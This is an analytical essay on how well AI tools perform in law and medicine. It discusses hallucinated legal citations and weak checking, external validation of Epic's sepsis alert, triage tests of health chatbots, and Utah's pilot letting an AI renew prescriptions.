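A law firm might reasonably expect a product made for legal research to be safer than ChatGPT. Many such products use retrieval-augmented generation, as AVA does, to base their answers on real legal documents. Casetext claimed this kind of method eliminated hallucinations, Thomson Reuters claimed it avoided them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

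In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested those claims in a preregistered study, recording their plan before collecting the results. They examined LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a leading general-purpose model at the time, but far more often than the vendors had advertised. If a lawyer's questions were about as difficult as the researchers' and errors were independent, the chance of at least one hallucination in five answers would be between 61% and 86%.

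Those rates describe products as they were in the first half of 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives them in the present tense, but a firm choosing a product today shouldn't treat them as current error rates, either to reject the product or to defend it.

The problem has continued in more recent court cases. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel. Vaquill reports that the appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A single case can't show how often CoCounsel makes mistakes.

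Magesh and Surani note that these products are hard for outsiders to evaluate because the systems are closed. But a firm with a subscription can test the product on research questions from finished cases, where its lawyers already know the answers.

### Why checking is a weak safeguard on its own

A lawyer who researches by hand has normally read each case before citing it, so the final citation check is a second look. When AI supplies the citations, the check may be the first time anyone at the firm reads the case. Suppose AI saves a lawyer five hours of research on a brief with 27 citations, and checking each one properly takes ten minutes. The checking takes four and a half hours, leaving a saving of 30 minutes. A lawyer who skips the check saves all five hours, and nobody will notice if the citations happen to be right.

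Faster checks exist, but they only catch some kinds of error.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Booth v. Allstate*, in the Lacey brief | Look up the citation |
| The case is real but the quotation is not | A line in the Lacey brief about using privilege as "both a sword and a shield" | Search the decision for the words |
| The case is real but does not support the point | *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, in the corrected Delaware brief | Read the decision |

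Software can do the first two checks in seconds. The third needs someone who understands the law, and it matters most to a judge deciding whether an argument is right. Deleting the quotation marks, as Richards, Layton & Finger did, would let a false statement pass the first two checks.

False citations are also easy to believe. The brief cited the non-existent *Booth v. Allstate* for a rule that some real courts have adopted, so an experienced insurance lawyer would have had little reason to question it. Wilner admitted that the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he tried to read the cases. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) argues that lawyers edit more lightly as AI does more of the drafting. This is a columnist's opinion, and nobody measured how carefully the firm's lawyers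 read the motion, but lighter editing would help explain why two layers of review failed.

Lawyers are most likely to skip a check when they are short of time, which is also when AI is most tempting. Copeland had a trial coming up, and Sullivan & Cromwell was filing an emergency motion. Judges' offices can skip checks too. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a federal judge explaining that a draft a law clerk prepared with the AI tool Perplexity became an official order without the several levels of review the judge's drafts normally get.

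Having more people on a case doesn't necessarily help, because each may assume someone else has checked. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas addressed this problem by ordering every lawyer named in the signature blocks of two defective filings to explain why it should not sanction them.

### The duty to verify and better models

Many lawyers would reply that no new safeguard is needed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. Will wrote that using generative AI is "not inherently problematic" if the lawyer carefully verifies the output. Charlotin's database includes only failures, so most lawyers who use AI may be checking its output properly.

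In litigation, someone else may also catch the errors in a filing. Opposing lawyers found those in the Sullivan & Cromwell and Delaware filings, and Wilner found those in Lacey's. A will, a contract or a letter from DoNotPay usually has no opponent looking for mistakes at the time, and a flaw in a will may not surface until after the person who made it has died.

The duty to verify settles who is responsible, but it doesn't make the checking reliable. According to Vaquill, the American Bar Association advises that the amount of verification should depend on the tool and the task. To follow that advice, a firm has to test how often its tool gets that task wrong.

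The other common reply is that models have improved. Better models leave fewer errors to catch, but they can also make people less watchful. If one citation in 100 is wrong, a brief with 27 citations has a 76% chance of containing no errors. A reviewer could easily check several such briefs in a row, find nothing and start to skim, even though about one in four would contain an error.

Banning AI isn't a simple solution either. K&L Gates restricted access to the tools, but false citations still arrived by email. The law firm Steptoe reported in July 2026 that a British legal taskforce had warned that lawyers who refuse to use AI at all could be liable.

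A firm that relies on checking could at least test its reviewers by putting 20 false citations into practice briefs, including some real cases that don't support the point, and counting how many they catch. If they caught 18, the check would have a sensitivity of 90%. If one citation in 100 were false and each brief had 27 citations, reviewers would still miss about one false citation for every 37 briefs. Sullivan & Cromwell's letter describes training modules and a system for tracking completion, but finishing a course doesn't show that a lawyer can spot a false citation in an urgent motion.

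## The Epic sepsis alert in hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, the company that supplied their medical record software. Researchers at one of the hospitals found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A nurse who gets an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis can't check it right away, because it may take hours to become clear whether the alert was right. The hospital therefore has to judge the system by its record over thousands of patients.

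### How the alert worked and spread

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make organs fail. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early changes in a patient's vital signs can have many other causes, and a nurse looking after several patients may not notice the pattern.

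Epic released a model in 2018 to detect this pattern. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that it uses 50 variables from the patient's record, including vital signs, test results, medication orders and past hospital visits. The model multiplies each variable by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that it calculated a new score every 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. Epic suggested a cutoff between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

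Hospitals gave the Epic alert only one task, monitoring patient records for signs of sepsis. Clinicians still examined patients and decided on treatment, so using it seemed much less risky than replacing a helpline's counsellors.

The decision was also easy, because the model came with software the hospitals already had. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the sepsis model.

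Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Barey said the model found about 10% more septic patients in time than SIRS, an older scoring method, while raising alerts for 27% fewer patients.

### The test at Michigan Medicine

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The test covered 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's area under the curve was only 0.63.

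Fierce Healthcare reported that 2,552 of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. At Michigan's cutoff of 6, the model caught 33% of these cases and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. The table converts those percentages into approximate numbers of hospitalisations.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 840 | 6,080 | 6,920 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,820 | 31,530 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

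The alert fired for 840 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It fired for 6,920 patients in total, so its positive predictive value was 12%, or about seven false alerts for each correct one. The absence of an alert was little reassurance, because about 95% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients.

An alert helps most when clinicians would otherwise have missed the patient. The researchers found that only 7% of the sepsis patients had been missed by clinicians and flagged by the model. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic described the result more favourably, saying the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Both figures evidently describe the same people, since 183 is 7% of the 2,552 sepsis patients.

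Staff would have had to review about 38 flagged patients to find each of those 183 patients. At ten minutes per review, finding one would have taken more than six hours. A hospital might consider this worthwhile for such a deadly condition, but only if its staff kept taking the alerts seriously. The model would have flagged about 22 new patients a day at Michigan Medicine, and only two or three of them would have had sepsis. According to STAT, the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

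### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Epic built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

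Another study supports this explanation. Dutta and colleagues note that when other researchers identified cases from diagnosis codes, the original model's area under the curve was 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

The model's inputs caused a second problem. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. Medication orders are among the inputs, so the score rises at 2:20. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A test that compares the score with the definition would count this as a warning 40 minutes early, although the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that such data can make a model very accurate but may enter the record too late to help clinicians act sooner.

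Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
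| Only those before clinicians also ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model performed slightly worse than chance before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because a patient's record also contains less information early in the stay. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the definition, so most of the model's apparent early warnings could have come after clinicians had begun to act.

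Results also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Houston.

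### Epic's reply

Epic objected that Michigan's cutoff was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses. It said a low cutoff suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one produces fewer false alarms. Epic also said that hospitals had to tune the model before using it and that customers could see its full formula and accuracy measurements.

The reply is only partly convincing. Michigan's cutoff was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have lowered the share of cases caught below 33%. The area under the curve doesn't depend on the cutoff, so changing it could not have improved the 0.63. Epic was right that each hospital should choose a cutoff based on its own patients, but doing this properly requires the same kind of local validation that exposed the model's weakness.

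There is some evidence that the original alert helped patients. One before-and-after study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. Dutta and colleagues warn, however, that the study relied on billing codes, and that staff who were more alert to sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases, which would make the death rate look better. In a randomised study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, patients whose records displayed the warning got antibiotics sooner. MetroHealth also gave pharmacists and doctors a shared procedure for responding, so the study tested the alert and the procedure together. A weak predictor may still be useful if somebody has time and instructions to follow up each alert.

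### The redesigned model

Epic started developing a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The company also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before clinical use, according to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (STAT). The new version combines many small decision trees and uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3.

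Three 2026 studies tested the Epic sepsis alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues examined 227,091 encounters at four health systems that were using it live (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues used scores from a silent run at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The table shows the results at cutoffs that caught about 60% of sepsis cases.

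| Study | Trained on local data | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value | False alerts per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% | 3 to 7 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 20% | 4 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |

This is an improvement. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and at the same sensitivity the old one had a positive predictive value of only 7% to 14%. Leakage also seems to be less of a problem. When they measured how well the new version anticipated clinicians' first suspicions, the area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham it held steady for scores calculated before clinicians ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, but dropped to 0.75 for scores calculated before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when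 they suspect sepsis.

A hospital can't copy another hospital's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert cutoff of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended starting with 25, which would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan and more at Emory, but with more false alarms at Emory than a cutoff of 37.

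Wong and colleagues also excluded patients from the 60% figure if they developed sepsis in the first hour without having had a complete blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as cases the model couldn't predict would lower its sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

None of these studies can fully count patients whose sepsis went unrecognised and untreated, because Sepsis-3 counts a case only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. The results also depend on the definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the same patients included 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 but 2,366 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting. Across three definitions, the area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

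The number of false alarms depends on how researchers count them. The new version calculates a score every 15 minutes, so a ten-day hospital stay produces almost 1,000 scores. Most studies use only each patient's highest score. Tuttle and colleagues also judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This method is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience, and it found 24 false alerts for each correct one instead of six. The area under the curve fell to 0.62. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 when they judged individual scores over eight hours, so training on local data may help a lot, though the two teams' methods differed.

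Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces interruptions. But muting the alert after a false alarm in the morning can suppress a correct warning in the afternoon. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, the model did barely better than chance. A hospital should therefore test the alert with its muting rule switched on.

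None of the three studies measured whether the new version saves lives. Many hospitals were slow to adopt it. In August 2025, three years after its release, 95 organizations representing 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still had the original.

### How many hospitals test their models

Epic's other models have had similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of the sepsis model and four others, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments. In these tests, the models were less accurate than Epic had reported, and their accuracy varied widely between hospitals.

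Many hospitals nevertheless use predictive models without testing all of them. According to the University of Minnesota, a study led by Paige Nong found that 61% of hospitals using such models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) reports newer results from a national survey.

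| Check, among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The two sets of figures differ less than they appear to. In the national survey, 63% of hospitals checked all or most of their models for accuracy in 2023, and 44% did so for bias, so Nong's percentages probably also count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. By that measure, testing increased between 2023 and 2024.

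The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, yet 15% didn't know whether anyone had checked the models' accuracy. Only about half of hospitals responded, and those that test their models may have been more willing to answer. The percentages also don't show how many patients each hospital's test included or whether the hospital acted on the results.

Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that got models from their record software vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. But a vendor's model may never have been built or tested on data from the hospital's own patients, so it needs local validation at least as much. Wealthier hospitals also tested more often, probably because they can afford the staff to do it.

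Small hospitals have the added difficulty of seeing too few sepsis cases to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. The two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months. If one of them had 50 cases and the model caught 30, its measured sensitivity would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Small hospitals with similar patients could pool their results to get a more precise estimate.

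### What hospital leaders mean by "safe to deploy"

Six hospital technology leaders described their standards in the Becker's Hospital Review article *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*. Valley Health System in New Jersey makes vendors complete a questionnaire about a model's design, bias, retraining and potential for hallucination. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools by risk and reserves the most thorough validation for those that influence diagnosis or treatment. WakeMed in North Carolina starts with small pilots among interested clinicians.

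These precautions are sensible, but not all of them would have exposed the problems with the sepsis alert. Epic could have answered a questionnaire honestly with its figure of 0.76 to 0.83. A small pilot would have shown staff how many false alarms they would get, but it would have shown how many cases the model missed only if someone also checked the patients who had no alert. Validation on the hospital's own records would have revealed both the false alarms and the missed cases. None of the six leaders gave a minimum sensitivity or a maximum number of false alarms, so it is unclear what result would make them reject a tool.

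Several of them emphasised human control. Neal Chawla, WakeMed's chief medical information officer, said his hospital had always kept a person between the AI and the patient. Jason La Marca of Mission Community Hospital in Los Angeles wants clinicians to be able to accept, reject or modify the AI's suggestions. This protects patients from a false alert, because a doctor can examine them and decide against treatment, but it does much less for patients the system misses. At Michigan Medicine, the system gave no timely alert in about 1,710 hospitalisations with sepsis, so clinicians had no suggestion to review.

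## AI that advises patients and renews prescriptions

The Epic sepsis alert warned clinicians, who could examine the patient before acting. A health chatbot advises patients directly, and in Utah an AI system can renew some prescriptions without a doctor's signature. The best models now diagnose better than general physicians when given a good description of the case, but patients often don't provide one and may not act on a correct answer.

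### Diagnosis from a case file

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system works in steps. It decides what to ask about the patient's history and which findings from the physical examination matter, then orders tests, reviews the results and orders more if needed. Software called an orchestrator coordinates this by simulating a panel of clinical experts. Most earlier medical models received all the symptoms and test results at once.

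The physicians in the study worked through the same kind of simulated case as the AI, asking questions and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports how often the AI and the physicians each reached the expected diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
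| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The 304 hard cases were highly unusual, and the physicians in the study worked alone, whereas in practice they could call a specialist. The 36% therefore doesn't mean that general physicians get most diagnoses wrong. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work, and MAI-DxO led by 33 percentage points on those too.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a second study in *Science*, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model real patients' cases from the hospital's emergency department. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, and the model matched or outperformed the doctors.

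Both results are strong evidence about diagnosis. But a case file already includes details such as when the pain started, and hospital staff had already examined the Boston patients. A chatbot has to get its information from someone who may be frightened or forgetful and doesn't know which details matter.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants used either an AI model or their usual sources of information to work out what might be wrong in ten medical scenarios and what kind of care to seek.

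When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named relevant conditions far more often than people using the models did, and those people did no better than the group using its usual sources. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how badly the human users would do. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated customers.

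In such a conversation, the user may leave out a symptom, the model may give a poor answer, or the user may ignore or misunderstand a good one. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026). The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information.

Losses at each step add up. Suppose 70% of users mention the decisive symptom, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and 60% of users who see the right answer accept it. Only about 40% of users would end up with the right condition. Raising the model's accuracy to 100% would add just two percentage points, while a chatbot that asked better questions could help far more.

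The participants worked from a script, which may have made them worse at describing symptoms than people who can feel them. Real patients have other problems, such as fear, pain or embarrassment, so the experiment could overestimate or underestimate how well they would do.

The models are also old now. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* mentions GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI says an earlier study, apparently this one, used a version of ChatGPT whose faults the company has partly corrected. That may well be true, but better answers from the model wouldn't prove that people now give it more information or follow its advice.

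Newer research rarely checks this. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review published in September 2026, found 96 articles on people using chatbots to look for health information. Most evaluated the chatbots' answers or people's reports of their experience, and few observed what people did. Only ten articles in the review covered symptom assessment and self-care.

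*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, did look at a system in use. It compared two versions of a triage product from Infermedica, which employs the researchers. One version asked fixed questions and the other held a conversation, but the same software did the medical reasoning in both, which helps isolate the effect of the conversation. However, users were not assigned at random, and the study measured what they intended to do after using the tool, which is weaker evidence than whether they got the right care.

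Microsoft's next study could provide better evidence. According to EconoTimes, the company plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess talk to MAI-DxO while physicians independently evaluate the same patients, but it has not given a start date.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chatbot told people to seek care soon enough. They ran the test on 9–11 January, according to their supplementary material.

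The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied each version 16 ways by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, or adding an obstacle to getting care. In each of the 960 resulting cases, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels using medical guidelines.

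In 33 of its 64 answers about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The figure attracted a lot of attention, but the answers covered only two medical situations, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. A supplementary test covered four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
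|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Counting all six emergencies lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health fails people with emergencies, because the researchers chose cases to stress the system, not to match the mix that users bring. The asthma result is still alarming because ChatGPT Health nearly always advised waiting, even though the patient had used an inhaler four times without relief. One answer mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but concluded that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure.

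Extra information sometimes made the advice worse. Test results greatly reduced false alarms about minor illnesses, but in the ketoacidosis case they led ChatGPT Health to treat an emergency as mild. When a suicidal patient had a method in mind, a crisis banner linking to the 988 Lifeline appeared in all 16 answers if ChatGPT Health was given no laboratory results, but in none of the 16 if it was given normal ones, even though normal blood tests don't show whether someone is safe from suicide. Only four of the 14 descriptions of suicidal patients triggered the banner at all.

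OpenAI told OPB that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. The company also says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That disclaimer is a weak defence against a triage test, because OpenAI expects the product to do triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote the company as saying that the product should judge "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician".

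### Retesting with different question formats

The objection about realism deserves more weight. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions, though they acknowledged that it might give more nuanced advice in an open conversation. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these rules mattered by giving the original 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, twice each in most formats. The table shows the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies.

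| What the model received | How it answered | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Message in a patient's words | One letter | 21% |

The models seemed much less safe in a realistic conversation at least partly because the four-level scale has no option for seeing a doctor the same day. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had given that advice, and the judges, which were two of the six models being tested, scored it as "within 24 to 48 hours". About 60% of the free-text answers also made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient had to check or report. In a real conversation, the patient could reply with that information.

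Whether it is safe to advise someone to see a doctor the same day depends on the patient and the time. A person with asthma who gets this advice at nine in the morning could see a doctor within an hour, but at eleven at night the same person might wait until the clinic opens.

The multiple-choice format could also make a model look worse than it was. In a separate experiment with the researchers' own asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models from Anthropic got the case right every time in both formats. A hospital that compared these models with a multiple-choice test might therefore reject Gemini for an error it would not make when answering patients in its own words.

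These results support OpenAI's complaint about the test, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test the product, which wasn't available in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health correctly advised going to the emergency department in only one of 16 versions of the symptoms-only asthma case. That version was the standard for comparison, so a tester who tried only that one would have missed the failure.

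A more realistic test would have people play the patients, let the chatbot ask its own questions, and record what each person decided to do. It would combine the human users of the Oxford experiment with the varied emergencies of the ChatGPT Health test. Testers would need to include night-time and weekend cases and repeat the test when OpenAI changed the model.

### Utah's handover of prescription renewals

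People can use ChatGPT Health without anyone first giving it a role. Utah's government, by contrast, formally allowed an AI system to do part of a doctor's job. Its agreement with Doctronic, a New York health technology company, lets the company's AI renew certain prescriptions on its own. The Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the United States in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

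The AI can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of certain drugs for long-term conditions, but only if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. According to Medical Economics (2026), it verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to continue the drug, and passes uncertain cases to human clinicians.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics", while the state's announcement said the AI would "legally participate in medical decision-making". The second description is more accurate. Most renewals may need little thought, but the person approving them is supposed to notice when a patient should stop the drug, change the dose or have a test.

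Deseret News (2026) reported that Doctronic's main evidence was the company's own claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Deciding how to treat a patient's problem is a different task from renewing a prescription, which requires checking whether anything has changed since a doctor chose the drug. A system could be good at planning treatment and poor at judging renewals.

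Besides that figure, the state relies on doctors' reviews of the first batch of renewals in each class of drugs, so the AI takes over in stages. These reviews test the AI on the actual job. Reviewing each class separately is sensible because good results with cholesterol drugs wouldn't show that the AI can handle blood thinners.

The smaller the batch, the less the review can show. If doctors checked 250 renewals in a class and found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Doctors who see the AI's decision before making their own may also be inclined to agree with it. The state could reduce this bias by having them decide first.

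Doctronic must also report to the state during the pilot. According to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*, the state will assess how promptly patients get refills, whether they keep taking their drugs, access, satisfaction, safety, workflow, and cost. An AI that approved every request could do well on everything except safety. Safety is also the hardest to measure, since a patient harmed by a drug may go to a hospital where the staff don't know about Doctronic.

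The company has malpractice insurance covering the AI's decisions. This gives injured patients a better chance of compensation and the insurer a reason to examine the risks. But insurers also cover risky activities for higher premiums, so a policy is not evidence that the system is safe.

### Doctors' and pharmacists' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter to the state complaining that the board had learned of the pilot agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Not consulting the board earlier was a serious omission, because it could have asked which patients need an examination or a blood test before a renewal. The state replied the next day, thanking the members for their clinical expertise and trying to answer their concerns (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence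 Policy, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

Drug Topics (2026) published a more specific objection from the pharmacy profession. Unlike a pharmacist, Doctronic's AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The AI could ask for a home reading, but some patients would have none, and the Oxford experiment suggests that others would leave out something important.

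Access to the patient's health record would help because it might show recent readings, kidney tests and other prescriptions, but the pilot began without requiring access. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considered whether to add the requirement, weighing the benefits against how little information American prescribers often have when they renew a drug.

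That comparison is partly fair, because a doctor approving a long list of requests at the end of the day may not measure anyone's blood pressure either. But the state would need to know how often doctors miss a reason to stop a drug before it could conclude that an AI with the same information is equally safe. A doctor who knows the patient may also remember something that isn't in the request. The state should have settled this question before the AI began renewing prescriptions, rather than four months after announcing the programme.

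It is unclear whether the pilot has made patients safer or less safe. Its end date is also uncertain. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a period of 12 months from signing. Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates the signing to October 2025, but the medical board's letter dates it to 6 January 2026. By April 2026, before the first pilot's year was over, Utah had widened the use of AI in prescribing through a second agreement, with Legion Health.

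### Whether agreement with doctors is the right measure

Agreement is an attractive measure because a company can compare its AI's decisions with doctors' in a few weeks, without waiting to see which patients come to harm. But agreement, like overall accuracy, can be high even when a system misses many dangerous cases. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for renewals, and doctors would stop 20 of those renewals for safety reasons.

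| | Approves everything | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe renewals stopped | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Safe renewals stopped | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Agreement with doctors | 98% | 99% | 97.6% |

System B is the safest but agrees with the doctors least. Each of its 22 false alarms would take a few minutes of a clinician's time and delay the patient's drug. System A matches Doctronic's 99% agreement rate but approves half of the unsafe renewals. Doctronic's system may be much better than System A, but the agreement rate can't show whether it is.

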